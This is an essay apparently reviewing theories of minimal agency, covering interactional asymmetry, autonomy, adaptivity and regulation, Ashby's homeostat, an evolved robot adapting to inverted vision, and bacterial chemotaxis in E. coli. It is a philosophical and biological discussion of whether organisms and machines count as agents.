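We can treat almost any collection of things as a system. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which make up a workplace only because someone uses them together. A clock's parts are mechanically connected, but which parts belong to the clock still depends on our interest in telling the time. Similarly, they think people usually call a robot an agent because its parts move around as a unit and the whole does something its designer finds useful.

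They argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer in this way. The observer is also an agent, so someone else would have to draw the observer's boundary, and so on without end. An organism avoids this regress because it marks itself off from its surroundings by continually rebuilding its parts and its membrane. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher Hans Jonas to say that its identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject."

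The regress argument shows only that some individuals must mark themselves off without an observer's help. An engineer could be such an individual and draw a robot's boundary, and the regress would stop with the engineer. To exclude the robot, one must add that an agent's boundary must be its own, which is close to the claim in dispute. A better reason for the condition may be that without it, we can't say exactly what acted. When the self-driving car brakes, the agent could be the car, the car together with a remote server, or the company's whole fleet.

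### The gliding bird and the diver

An individual and its environment constantly influence each other, and this mutual influence is called their coupling. But an agent also does things, in a way the sun does not when it "rises." The condition of interactional asymmetry is meant to capture this difference.

One possible test for agency is whether the system supplies the energy, but gliding birds seem to be a counterexample. A cell uses its own energy when it pumps out ions or swims, but not when water rushes in and bursts it or a current carries it away. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and controls its flight with very small movements, yet gliding toward a target still seems to be something the bird does. We could say that the wing movements cause the flight, but then we are no longer judging by what supplies the energy.

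Another test is statistical. We might call a system the source of an interaction if changes in the system regularly precede changes in its environment and help to predict them. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such measures rest on assumptions that may not hold in most cases, such as that the statistics stay constant over time. They also compare a person who dives off a cliff into the ocean with a person who falls off. In both descents, gravity, air friction and wind determine nearly everything. The two events differ physically only for a split second, and a statistical measure would probably miss that difference without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

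They therefore settle for a weaker requirement than causing the whole event. The agent must modulate the coupling, which means changing the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. They write this as three equations:

1. dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
2. dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
3. Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The functions F and G give the rates at which these states change, dS/dt and dE/dt. Both functions depend on S and E, which makes the coupling symmetrical. Q is the set of conditions and constraints on the coupling, including some inside the agent, and p stands for the ones that the agent changes. The function H determines Δp, the change in p, from the agent's state during an interval T.

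The asymmetry comes from the equation for Δp, which includes S but not E. The environment may change p by accident, but it typically doesn't. Before the dive, the diver and the solid ground push against each other. The muscle movements of the jump are changes in S, and they change p by removing the ground's constraint on the diver, who then falls. A few metres back from the edge, the same movements would produce only a hop, so the effect of the action also depends on the rest of Q. The interval T matters because an agent need not always be in control. The diver controls the coupling at the edge but has very little control in the air.

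If a gust of wind blows someone off the cliff, the wind changes p, so that person does not meet the condition. Tripping is a harder case, because a stumble also consists of muscle movements that end a person's contact with the ground, and nothing in the equations distinguishes it from a dive. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetry doesn't fully capture whether a modulation aims at a particular outcome, so they add normativity.

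### Normativity and five test cases

The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body and change how it interacts with things around it. We don't call them actions, because they don't serve any of the person's goals. The person modulates their coupling with the environment but doesn't regulate it, because regulation can succeed or fail by some norm. For example, someone reaching for a cup can miss it, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

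The norm must also be the system's own. In the simplest organisms, such norms come from precariousness, as in the dependence argument. People also acquire norms from psychological and cultural life, and these count as their own too.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
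| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it produces its own organization and membrane | No, its organization does not drive the process | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes, the movements come from the person's body | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother drives the interaction | Yes, its temperature stays within the limits for survival | No |
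| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes, the swimming helps it maintain itself | Yes |

The kitten shows that an interaction can satisfy a system's norms even though the system did not bring it about. The same is true of a patient during an operation. The tremor is the reverse case, in which the system produces the interaction but no norm of its own guides it. (A kitten that crawls toward its mother for warmth would presumably pass, so the verdict applies to the particular interaction and not to kittens in general.)

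Passive osmosis also contrasts with the sodium pump. Barandiaran and colleagues treat ion pumping as one of the simplest ways an organism regulates its exchanges. Their view is broader than Arnellos and Moreno's definition of action, which requires a useful change in the environment. Barandiaran now calls the second condition "causal asymmetry." He still accepts a membrane's control of food and waste as a minimal candidate for agency, but finds agency easier to recognize in motion.

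These verdicts fit ordinary judgments well, but the three conditions came from those judgments, and none of the five cases is a machine. The table therefore gives little independent support for using the conditions in cases where people disagree.

### The clauses of the 2009 definition

The three conditions describe an agent without explaining what kind of organization could produce one. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore offer what they call a generative definition. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

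1. S is an open autonomous system in E, meaning that:
   - S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation;
   - E consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects; and
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively, meaning that:
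   - S alters the constraints that determine the coupling; and
   - this alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

A protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, can illustrate the clauses. Barandiaran describes one with three reactions, in which A, B and C are molecules, F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

One trip around the cycle turns one A into two, and the M molecules assemble into a membrane that encloses the reactions. Each reaction supplies an ingredient for the next, so together they form the network S, while the supply of food belongs to E. The network also gives rise to norms. B has to produce M fast enough to replace decaying membrane, and the membrane has to let in enough food to keep the cycle running, but not so much that the protocell bursts. If the membrane's permeability never changed, the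 protocell would be an autonomous system but apparently not an agent. It would become an agent by altering that permeability in a way that helped the reactions continue.

The 2009 definition uses broad terms like "depends" and "enables" so that it covers many kinds of process, but this makes the network clause easy to satisfy. The water cycle seems to pass as a network, because each stage feeds another and would stop without the rest. Montévil and Mossio later excluded the water cycle by looking at constraints, but the 2009 definition would have to exclude it because it does not adaptively modulate its coupling.

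The adaptivity clause seems too strict for a different reason. An animal that eats a poisonous berry changes its coupling with the environment in a way that harms it. Read literally, the clause implies that the animal is not an agent in that interaction, although the normativity condition was supposed to allow actions to fail. A shorter version of the definition requires only that the system be *capable* of adaptive regulation, which is presumably the intended meaning.

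They also require the regulation to come from the system as a whole. If one part regulated everything else by a fixed norm, whatever state the system was in, they would consider that part an external constraint on the system. They leave open how to classify reflexes, which is difficult because a reflex can help an animal while working independently of the rest of its body.

### Autonomous networks other than metabolism

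The definition does not mention metabolism, so its network could consist of chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops between sensing and moving, or social habits. Barandiaran and colleagues differ from Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, who tie autonomy to biological organization. On the 2009 account, being alive is enough for agency, at least in conditions that require an organism to regulate its interactions, but it isn't necessary. One animal may also contain several autonomous networks that share the same material.

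Smoking might be an example. Each cigarette helps sustain the craving that leads to the next one, so the habit could maintain itself while it damages the smoker's lungs. The definition allows this because an adaptive change only has to maintain *some* of the system's processes. This doesn't establish whether a real smoking habit meets the rest of the definition.

The argument that agency depends on constitutive autonomy ties a system's norms to its continued existence. Given this flexibility, what continues could be a habit or a pattern of activity instead of a body. This makes the argument more plausible for animals and people, who pursue many goals that have little to do with survival. It also makes it a weaker argument against machine agency, because a robot might sustain such a pattern without producing any of its own hardware.

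Barandiaran and colleagues saw this possibility as an opportunity for robotics, but they set a demanding standard. They did not consider a system that merely optimizes a function fixed from outside to be a model of agency. An artificial agent would have to benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that mattered for its own continued activity.

### Minimal and adaptive agents

In *Biological Autonomy*, Moreno and Mossio stay closer to biology and understand agency as the interactive side of an organism's closure of constraints. A minimal agent only has to control its exchanges with its environment in ways that help maintain that closure. An adaptive agent can also modify its interactions when conditions change.

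A protocell that builds a pump with a fixed rate might last a long time in stable surroundings, but it could not respond if the water became much saltier. A protocell that could speed up its pump would be adaptive, at least in a simple way. Moreno and Mossio call a system autonomous only if it has both closure and adaptive agency, and they regard any such system as alive. They think autonomy involves more than preserving the organism's current condition, because an adaptive organism can change its organization to keep existing.

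The two accounts therefore use "autonomy" and "adaptivity" differently. In the 2009 definition, a system can be autonomous before it is an agent, and an adaptive change is any change in the coupling that helps to maintain the system. In Moreno and Mossio's account, autonomy already includes agency, and adaptivity is a capacity to cope with new conditions. The protocell with the constant pump seems to be a minimal agent for Moreno and Mossio but not an agent under the 2009 definition, because it never alters the constraints on its coupling.

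All known organisms are adaptive, so anyone looking for a merely minimal agent would have to look at the origin of life or try to make one. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, and argues that even people who want to build the latter must study how biology produced agents. Defenders of the theory disagree about whether a merely minimal agent would be a genuine agent.

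### Telling a parameter from a variable

Barandiaran and colleagues' account of asymmetry requires the agent to change a parameter, a quantity that stays fixed in a mathematical model while the variables change. They admit this is a weakness in their equations, because the modeller often chooses what counts as a parameter.

Suppose that food seeps through a protocell's membrane. Let x be the concentration of food inside, e the concentration outside, and p the permeability of the membrane. Ignoring the food that the reactions use up, dx/dt = p(e − x), so food enters faster when the membrane is more permeable or the difference in concentration is greater. If p is a parameter, the protocell modulates its coupling with the environment whenever it changes p. But another modeller could treat p as a variable with its own equation, dp/dt = h(x), where h describes how the permeability responds to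 the food inside. The protocell's state then consists of x and p, and the model describes a protocell and an environment that influence each other, with no separate equation for modulation. Only the first model shows an asymmetry, although the chemistry is the same in both.

The authors reply that modellers cannot turn every constraint into a variable in this way, citing the diver's relation to the cliff edge. This doesn't help with the membrane, whose permeability is easy to treat as a variable. One might instead borrow a rule from Montévil and Mossio and require a parameter to stay the same while the process it shapes is running. The diver passes this test because the ground stays out of reach for the whole fall. The gliding bird may not, since it can keep adjusting its wings as the wind changes, and the bird was one of the reasons for defining asymmetry by modulation.

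Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer say in *Laying down a forking path* that modulation can change which variables and parameters a system has, and even the laws that govern its dynamics. If so, no fixed set of equations could account for every modulation over an organism's life. This seems right for growth and learning, but it gives us no way to choose between the two models of how the protocell's membrane behaves over the next minute.

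In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia object to choosing the parameters in advance. They also doubt that individuality comes before the other two conditions, because all three may arise together in living things. They propose to measure agency by watching how the boundary of the most integrated part of a system shifts over time.

Their model has a sensor, a motor and an environment, each with two possible states, which affect one another in a loop. The motor also affects the sensor directly, with a strength they can vary. For each state of the model, they calculate Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory. Roughly, Φ measures how much of a group of components' influence on its own past and future states would disappear if the group were cut in two. When the motor's direct effect on the sensor is weak, the whole model has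 the highest Φ. When this effect is strong, the sensor and motor alone have the highest Φ, and they hardly respond to the environment. At a strength of around 1.1, the highest Φ switches back and forth between the whole model and the sensor and motor alone. Aguilera and colleagues interpret this as an agent opening and closing its coupling with the environment.

They measure the shifting by A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|. ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole model, and the angle brackets mean an average over the states the model passes through. If the same group always has the higher Φ, the two terms are equal and A is zero. If which group has the higher Φ changes, positive and negative values of ΔΦ partly cancel in the second term, so A is greater than zero. They also evolved simulated agents to stay in whichever of two squares had a light on. When the task was not trivial,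 the successful agents were close to a similar transition.

This method does not require labelling p as a parameter, but the experimenters still decide in advance what the model's elements are. A also leaves out norms and self-production. The sensor and motor produce none of their own parts, and in the first experiment they had no task to succeed or fail at. A could be a useful measure of interactional asymmetry, but by the 2009 definition it would not measure agency.

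### Whether agency belongs to the situation

A dive requires a cliff edge as well as a diver. In *Situated Agency*, McGann takes this dependence on circumstances further, arguing that if agency consists in modulating a coupling, it must take place between the agent and its environment, not inside the agent. McGann concludes that agency happens in situations, though these situations must contain agents.

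McGann extends the argument to norms. Whether a tailor cuts a piece of cloth well depends on the garment, the fabric, the tools and current fashions. The tailor did not invent most of these standards, and many belong to the trade or the wider society. McGann also draws on the psychologist Roger Barker, whose team spent years observing daily life in a small town. The team found that some aspects of children's behaviour could be predicted better from the setting, such as a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game, than from the individual child's tendencies.

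An arithmetic class would not itself be an agent under the 2009 definition, because the walls that bound it do not maintain themselves. McGann suggests that some institutions might be agents, if they keep themselves going through their members' activities. The members would still be agents, since an institution could act through people somewhat as people act through their cells.

Barker's findings show that settings help explain behaviour, but they leave open whose norms are involved. A child who shouts during an arithmetic class, for example, breaks a rule that the school made. Barandiaran and colleagues already allow for social norms, as long as the individual internalizes them and is affected by success or failure, even if only in his or her social identity. Di Paolo has since developed a more relational view of agency, but still holds that a situated system must meet certain minimal organizational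 conditions to be an agent. The disagreement is partly about emphasis. McGann (2020) observes in *Convergently Emergent* that some researchers in this area accuse others of overemphasizing the environment, and are accused in return of overemphasizing the agent.

The tailor example still poses a problem for anyone who wants to use the 2009 definition to deny that machines are agents. If a norm can originate outside a person and become that person's own, a delivery robot's goal might become the robot's own even though engineers chose it. Anyone who denies this has to appeal to the effects of failure instead of the origin of the goal. A tailor who keeps ruining cloth may lose customers and eventually stop being a tailor, whereas a wrong delivery has no effect on the robot unless its owners respond.

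## Adaptivity and the limits within which a system survives

The argument that agency depends on constitutive autonomy ties a system's norms to its continued existence. Because a system either exists or doesn't, the argument has no obvious way to account for warnings that come before failure, such as the complaints a tailor who keeps ruining cloth will probably hear before the business closes. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) identifies the same gap in the theory of autopoiesis.

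Three years earlier, Andreas Weber and Varela had argued that autopoiesis gives an organism purposes of its own. Di Paolo objected that autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a network either produces its components and boundary or it doesn't. A well-fed cell and a cell an hour from starvation both do, so both count equally as autopoietic. An observer may know that the second cell is in trouble, but the definition doesn't require the cell to register the trouble or respond to it. The theory therefore has no place for illness, fatigue and stress, which are all ways of doing badly while still alive. Barrett calls the original framework "purely proscriptive," meaning that it rules out only what would destroy the system.

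### Telling better from worse

Di Paolo's remedy was to add adaptivity. A system can survive only in some states, and the viability boundary is the limit of those states. When an adaptive system gets close enough to this boundary, it distinguishes changes that move it closer from changes that move it away, and acts to reverse the dangerous ones before it reaches the boundary. It only needs to be able to do this in some circumstances, since no organism can cope with everything.

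The definition concerns tendencies, so applying it requires knowing more than a system's current state. Someone who is bleeding and someone who is recovering from a bleed may have the same amount of blood at a given moment, but only the person who is bleeding is in growing danger.

*From autopoiesis to self-optimization* (Froese, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents adaptivity as part of a "hidden complexity" in the original idea of autopoiesis, which later work made explicit. Di Paolo's objection suggests the stronger claim that a system could be autopoietic without being adaptive. The protocell whose membrane never changes its permeability would be an example, since it rebuilds itself but does not respond to danger.

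Adaptivity also differs from robustness, the ability to keep going despite disturbances. A bacterium's rigid wall makes it robust, but the wall is there whether or not the cell is in danger. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, complain that biologists tend to classify responses to disturbances by their effects and pay too little attention to how the system produces those responses. This can put a cell's genetic switches in the same category as Le Chatelier's principle, by which a chemical mixture at equilibrium shifts in the direction that counteracts a change.

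### A store that runs down

Suppose a simple creature can store 50 units of energy, uses 2 units a minute, and dies if its store falls to 20. Starting with a full store, it would live for 15 minutes without food. It turns toward food after 10 minutes, when the store reaches 30, and has 5 minutes left to get there. If the trip takes 4 minutes, it arrives with 22 units and recovers, but if the trip takes 6, it dies a minute before reaching the food.

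The viability boundary is 20. The creature dies below that level, so it can't learn where the boundary is by crossing it. The trigger is 30, the level at which some mechanism in the creature changes what the creature does. The trigger could be in the wrong place. If it were 18, the creature would die before the mechanism operated. We can call 18 a bad trigger without asking what anyone wanted from the creature, which is why the boundary looks like a source of norms.

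Anticipation would mean leaving at a time that depends on the trip ahead. If the creature loses r units a minute and the trip takes d minutes, it has to leave while its store is above 20 + rd. At a loss of 2 units a minute, it needs more than 28 units for the 4-minute trip and more than 32 for the 6-minute trip. If cold weather doubles the loss, even the 4-minute trip requires more than 36 units, and a creature that waits until its store falls to 30 will die on the way to food it could reach in ordinary weather. A creature that could estimate r and d would leave in time in all three cases. A creature with a fixed trigger of 40 would too, but in ordinary weather it would set off 5 minutes after every full meal, however close the food was.

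The creature with a fixed trigger measures the level of its store but not the store's tendency to rise or fall, so it does not clearly meet Di Paolo's definition. Between meals the store only falls, so a level of 30 reliably indicates that the creature is heading for the boundary, but during a meal the same level does not. If the creature arrives at food with 22 units and has eaten enough to reach 25, a rule to look for food whenever the store is below 30 will make it walk away from the food in front of it. A creature that could tell a rising store from a falling one would stay.

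Another creature never looks for food, but its metabolism slows as its store shrinks, so that each minute it uses 4 percent of what is left. It also starts by losing 2 units a minute, but it takes nearly 23 minutes to fall to 20. This makes it more robust than a creature that never looks for food and has a constant metabolism, and it could survive a longer wait for food to drift by. But it is not adaptive, because the same rule applies at 50 units as at 21, and nothing in the creature responds to whether the store is rising or falling.

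The example also shows a problem with using adaptivity to explain what is good or bad *for* a system. Suppose the store is at 31 and the nearest food is 6 minutes away. Even if the creature left immediately, its store would run out on the way. Yet it has not reached its trigger, so it carries on as if it had just eaten. Its state is very bad if badness consists in closeness to death, but not yet bad if badness consists in how the creature responds. Barrett seems right to argue that adaptivity clarifies how a system's self-production connects with the way it makes sense of its surroundings, but leaves the nature of value ambiguous. With a fixed trigger, the creature distinguishes only between being fine and being in danger, while an observer who knows about the boundary can draw many finer distinctions that make no difference to what the creature does.

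### Regulation as control over other constraints

In a real cell, something must act as the trigger. Bich and colleagues argue that this requires a second-order constraint, which acts on other constraints in response to a change in the cell or its surroundings. They call only this kind of control "regulation". Barandiaran and colleagues use the word more broadly, without requiring a separate controlling part.

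Bich and colleagues contrast regulation with dynamic stability, in which the whole network absorbs a disturbance through the ordinary interactions of its parts. Their most difficult case is feedback inhibition, a form of negative feedback in which the product of a chain of enzymes accumulates, binds to an enzyme earlier in the chain and slows it down. They classify this as dynamic stability because the enzyme, the product and the rate of production all depend directly on one another through changes in concentration, and no separate part does the controlling. Many biologists would call it regulation, and Bich and colleagues concede that it is a borderline case and a rather sophisticated form of stability.

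For a subsystem to count as regulatory, they set five requirements:

1. The cell itself produces the subsystem.
2. The subsystem is decoupled from the processes it controls, meaning that its activity does not depend on how much of it the cell is making.
3. A specific change inside or outside the cell activates it.
4. It switches the cell from one way of running its metabolism to another.
5. The new way of running copes with the change that set off the switch.

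Their main example is the *lac* operon, a set of bacterial genes for three enzymes involved in digesting lactose. A bacterium has neither the room nor the energy to make every protein it has genes for, and glucose is a better fuel than lactose, so these enzymes are usually a waste. A protein called the *lac* repressor binds to the DNA and blocks the genes. Lactose disables the repressor, but the cell also needs a second protein to help start reading the genes, and that protein works only when glucose is scarce. The cell therefore makes the enzymes in quantity only when it has lactose and little glucose.

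Each cell contains only about four copies of the repressor, and this number stays fairly constant. Lactose acts by altering the repressor's shape. The cell builds the repressor, but the repressor's activity depends on its structure and on the sugar that binds to it, not on how fast the cell builds it. Bich and colleagues call this decoupling. In feedback inhibition, by contrast, the product has its effect by accumulating.

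They think decoupling matters for speed as well as for definitions. In a distributed network, a compensating change has to spread through many local interactions, which takes longer as the network grows. A dedicated switch can trigger the appropriate response without this delay. It can also evolve without disturbing the core metabolism, and further switches that control the first ones can then develop. Bich (2018), in *Robustness and autonomy in biological systems*, accordingly treats regulation as one of several ways organisms can be robust, but one that also makes greater complexity possible.

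This account does not fully match Di Paolo's. The *lac* operon responds to sugars, and nothing in it measures how close the cell is to starving. Like the creature's trigger of 30, the presence of lactose without glucose is a proxy for a situation in which the cell would do worse if it changed nothing. Di Paolo also doesn't require a separate subsystem, so a network that responded as a whole to dangerous tendencies could presumably be adaptive without regulating anything in Bich and colleagues' sense. Their criterion is easier to apply to a real cell, because biologists can look for the regulatory subsystem. But it is less closely connected to Di Paolo's original question of how a state can be better or worse for the system that is in it.

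### Ashby's homeostat

The requirement that the cell produce its own regulator excludes any regulator an engineer installs, but machines can otherwise do much of what Bich and colleagues describe. An early example is the homeostat, which W. Ross Ashby presents in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted to explain how a nervous system can arrive at suitable behaviour that nobody has specified beforehand.

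The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. When a magnet swings away from the centre, its unit sends a current that pushes the magnets of the other three. The further the magnet swings, the larger the current. Adjustable controls set how strongly each current pushes and in which direction. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after a disturbance, but with others each swing makes the next one larger, and the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster.

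Ashby then connected some of these settings to four stepping switches, one for each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, with values taken from a table of random numbers, so there were 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations. When a magnet swung past about 45 degrees, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back. Once the machine reached a stable combination, the switches stopped moving. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Unlike an ordinary stable system, which corrects disturbances in one fixed way, an ultrastable system changes how it corrects them when its current way fails.

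In a test with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection, which made the unit unstable. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. After he reversed the connection again, the switch moved through three positions that didn't work and stopped at the fourth. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and it became unstable again when he removed the fibre.

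Ashby compared the homeostat to an aircraft's automatic pilot. A correctly connected autopilot levels the plane when it rolls. If a mechanic connects the controls in reverse, the autopilot keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat connected in reverse would also make the roll worse at first, but once the plane had tilted far enough, the homeostat would change its own settings until one of them levelled the plane.

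Ashby argued that animals adapt in the same way. One of his examples came from the biologist Herbert Jennings, who had studied *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When a cloud of carmine grains drifts into its mouth, *Stentor* at first carries on as normal, but if the grains keep coming, it bends to one side. If this doesn't help, it briefly reverses the beating of its hairs to drive the grains away, and eventually it contracts. The grains do no harm at first but interfere with its normal functions if they continue. Ashby inferred that an animal that adapts by trial and error must change its behaviour at values between its normal state and the limits of survival. In the energy example, the trigger of 30 lies between the full store and death at 20 for the same reason.

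The space between trigger and limit also determines how much trial and error an animal has time for. Under Ashby's rules for trial and error, each trial need only differ from the last, not improve on it. If the creature in the example needed 2 minutes for each trial, it could complete only two before it died, and a fix found on the fourth attempt would come too late.

The homeostat never faces such a deadline. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit, and when a magnet crosses it, a switch moves. The machine doesn't begin to fall apart at 46 degrees, or at any other angle that the magnets reach in his tests, so it has a trigger but no viability boundary. Ashby could also make it stabilize around almost any rule he liked. In one experiment he acted as an animal trainer. Whenever he pushed the first magnet and the second moved the same way, he forced the third to an extreme position, which made the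 switches step. After two of these "punishments", the second magnet moved the opposite way, as he wanted. The homeostat had changed its own settings to meet a standard that Ashby set.

Bich and Arnellos argue that autopoietic theory is "radically incompatible" with Ashby's approach, even though it referred to ultrastability a few times in its early years. The homeostat shows why, since Ashby took for granted that certain variables had to stay within limits and asked how a system could keep them there. Maturana and Varela wanted to explain how a system with such limits comes to exist at all. Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity needs both the limits and a response that keeps the system within them. A creature that has limits but no such response merely persists, while the homeostat responds but has no limits of its own.

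### The robot with inverted vision

Animals can adjust to surprising changes in their own bodies. Ashby describes an experiment in which the researcher Marina cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them in crossed positions. The muscle that had turned the eye outward now turned it inward. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together.

Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) reported a comparable adjustment in a simulated robot that had to approach a series of lights. Its controller was a network of simulated neurons whose activity varied continuously, and each neuron had a range within which its activity was supposed to stay. A neuron's connections could change only while its activity was outside this range. This is Ashby's idea on a smaller scale, with a trigger in every neuron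 instead of one for each magnet.

Di Paolo designed the network's connections through artificial evolution, in which a program tests many variants, keeps the ones that score best and varies them again. Robots scored well if they kept approaching the lights over a long period and their neurons stayed within their ranges throughout.

Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right vision. This makes a robot that steers toward the brighter side turn the wrong way, and at first the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases the neurons also left their ranges, and the connections began to change. After a long time, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to sensor sensitivity and motor strength. Di Paolo described these results as promising but preliminary.

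The recovery is impressive partly because no neuron has any information about whether the robot is succeeding. Each neuron's connections respond to its own activity. Evolution probably favoured networks whose neurons tended to stay within their ranges when the robot was approaching lights and to leave them when it wasn't. But this link comes from how the networks were scored. Another network might settle back within its ranges while the robot was driving away from every light, and then its connections would stop changing and the robot would never recover.

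Di Paolo chose the bounds on the neurons' activity and chose to reward robots for staying within them. When a neuron crosses its bounds, only its connections change. The robot does not weaken or lose parts, and one that never found another light would continue for as long as the simulation ran. The program discarded low-scoring robots between generations of the artificial evolution, but their failure did not wear them down while they were driving around. The robot therefore responds to departures from a norm, much as an adaptive system would, but nothing in the robot makes those departures bad for it.

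The robot still works as a model of adaptation because it shows that a system can recover from a disruption without any mechanism built for that disruption. An autopilot with reversed controls cannot do this. The robot has half of what adaptivity requires under the stricter definition Di Paolo gave five years later.

If the robot had a battery and its run ended when the charge fell too low, its survival would have a limit, but an arbitrary one, like the stipulated limit of 20 for the creature with the energy store. A programmer could change the robot's limit from 20 to 10 by editing one number, without changing anything else about the robot. Rewarding the robot for keeping its charge up leaves that number equally arbitrary. Robots built around self-sustaining habits offer one alternative, because they can lose a pattern of behaviour rather than a charge. Another is simulated protocells, whose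 limits follow from how fast the modelled membrane decays and how fast the modelled reactions replace it. A programmer can't move the point of collapse without changing the chemistry that keeps the protocell together.

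## Bacterial chemotaxis as the standard example of minimal agency

Living cells have survival limits of this kind, and many bacteria can also swim toward food and away from some poisons, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Biologists understand it best in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In the 2009 table by Barandiaran and colleagues, only the swimming bacterium counted as an agent, partly because its swimming helps it maintain itself. Whether swimming helps depends on what the bacterium responds to.

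### From receptor to motor

*E. coli* swims with several long filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight line, called a run. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing a new direction. Because the cell can't steer, it can only change how long it runs before it next tumbles.

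Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, describe the proteins that control this:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractants outside the cell, such as the amino acids serine and aspartate.
2. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY.
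3. CheY with a phosphate group binds to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
4. Another enzyme, CheZ, quickly removes the phosphate, so the signal soon fades if CheA stops sending it.

When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, the motors keep turning counterclockwise and the run continues.

These steps alone would make the cell tumble less wherever there was a lot of attractant, even if it was swimming away from the source. A slower process, methylation, prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. When the concentration of an attractant rises, CheA's activity drops almost at once, and then added methyl groups gradually bring it back to its usual level. Until they do, the number of methyl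 groups reflects the concentration a few moments earlier, which is why biologists describe methylation as a short-term memory. Binding reflects the current concentration, so CheA's activity depends on whether the concentration has been rising or falling.

Kargeti and colleagues also tested which parts of the pathway *E. coli* needs for chemotaxis. They deleted genes for different parts and then, over 30 rounds, selected the descendants that spread furthest through soft agar. Strains without CheA, CheY or the receptors never improved. Strains without CheR, which can't add the methyl groups, eventually spread about half as far as ordinary *E. coli*. One of these evolved strains also drifted up chemical gradients in liquid without the usual memory, though less efficiently than ordinary *E. coli*.

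### How unequal runs produce a drift

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single bacteria in three dimensions. One of their plots, reproduced in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility*, shows a cell making 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres a second. A run and a tumble together averaged a little over a second. A mutant that couldn't perform chemotaxis swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run.

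The numbers vary a good deal between experiments. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* tracked 2,551 cells of the same strain and found typical runs of 0.64 seconds, tumbles of 0.19 seconds and an average speed of 40 micrometres a second. The paper attributes the higher speed to different growth or swimming media, and notes that the earlier method could not follow the fastest cells. *Run-and-tumble dynamics of Escherichia coli is governed by its mechanical properties* also points out that researchers don't always define a tumble the same way.

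For a simple example, suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second. Its runs last 1.5 seconds when it heads up the gradient and 1 second when it heads down, and each tumble lasts 0.1 seconds. Suppose also that it alternates between the two directions. It swims 30 micrometres up and 20 micrometres down, for a net gain of 10 micrometres. The two runs and two tumbles take 2.7 seconds, so the cell drifts up the gradient at 10/2.7, or about 3.7 micrometres a second. In general,

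drift = v(t₁ − t₂)/(t₁ + t₂ + 2t₃),

where v is the swimming speed, t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the runs up and down, and t₃ is the length of a tumble. If all runs lasted 1.5 seconds, the drift would be zero. At 3.7 micrometres a second, a cell takes four and a half minutes to climb one millimetre, and it spends much of that time swimming the wrong way.

The drift in the example is 18.5 percent of the swimming speed, close to what real cells achieve. In *Local chemotactic response of Escherichia coli in fluid and near surfaces*, Gargasson, Bouvard and colleagues (2025) placed *E. coli* in a channel with a steady gradient of the attractant methylaspartate. The cells drifted toward the higher concentration at about 20 percent of their average speed along that direction. The concentration averaged 100 micromolar and rose by 200 micromolar per millimetre, so a run of 20 micrometres straight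 up the gradient would have raised the concentration around the cell by only about 4 percent.

Gargasson and colleagues found that between roughly 1 and 10,000 micromolar, the drift is proportional to the gradient divided by the concentration. A cell therefore responds to the percentage change in concentration, and the same gradient produces half the drift when the background concentration is twice as high.

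The drift disappeared near the top and bottom of the channel. Bacteria swim in circles near a surface, and Gargasson and colleagues think this turns them around before the chemical signal can take effect. The signalling pathway is the same there, but it no longer produces drift, just as a diver's jump produces only a hop if made a few metres back from the cliff edge.

### Attractants that do not feed the cell

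The *E. coli* in this experiment swam toward methylaspartate even though they can't metabolize it. Methylaspartate attracts them because it resembles aspartate closely enough to bind to the same receptor.

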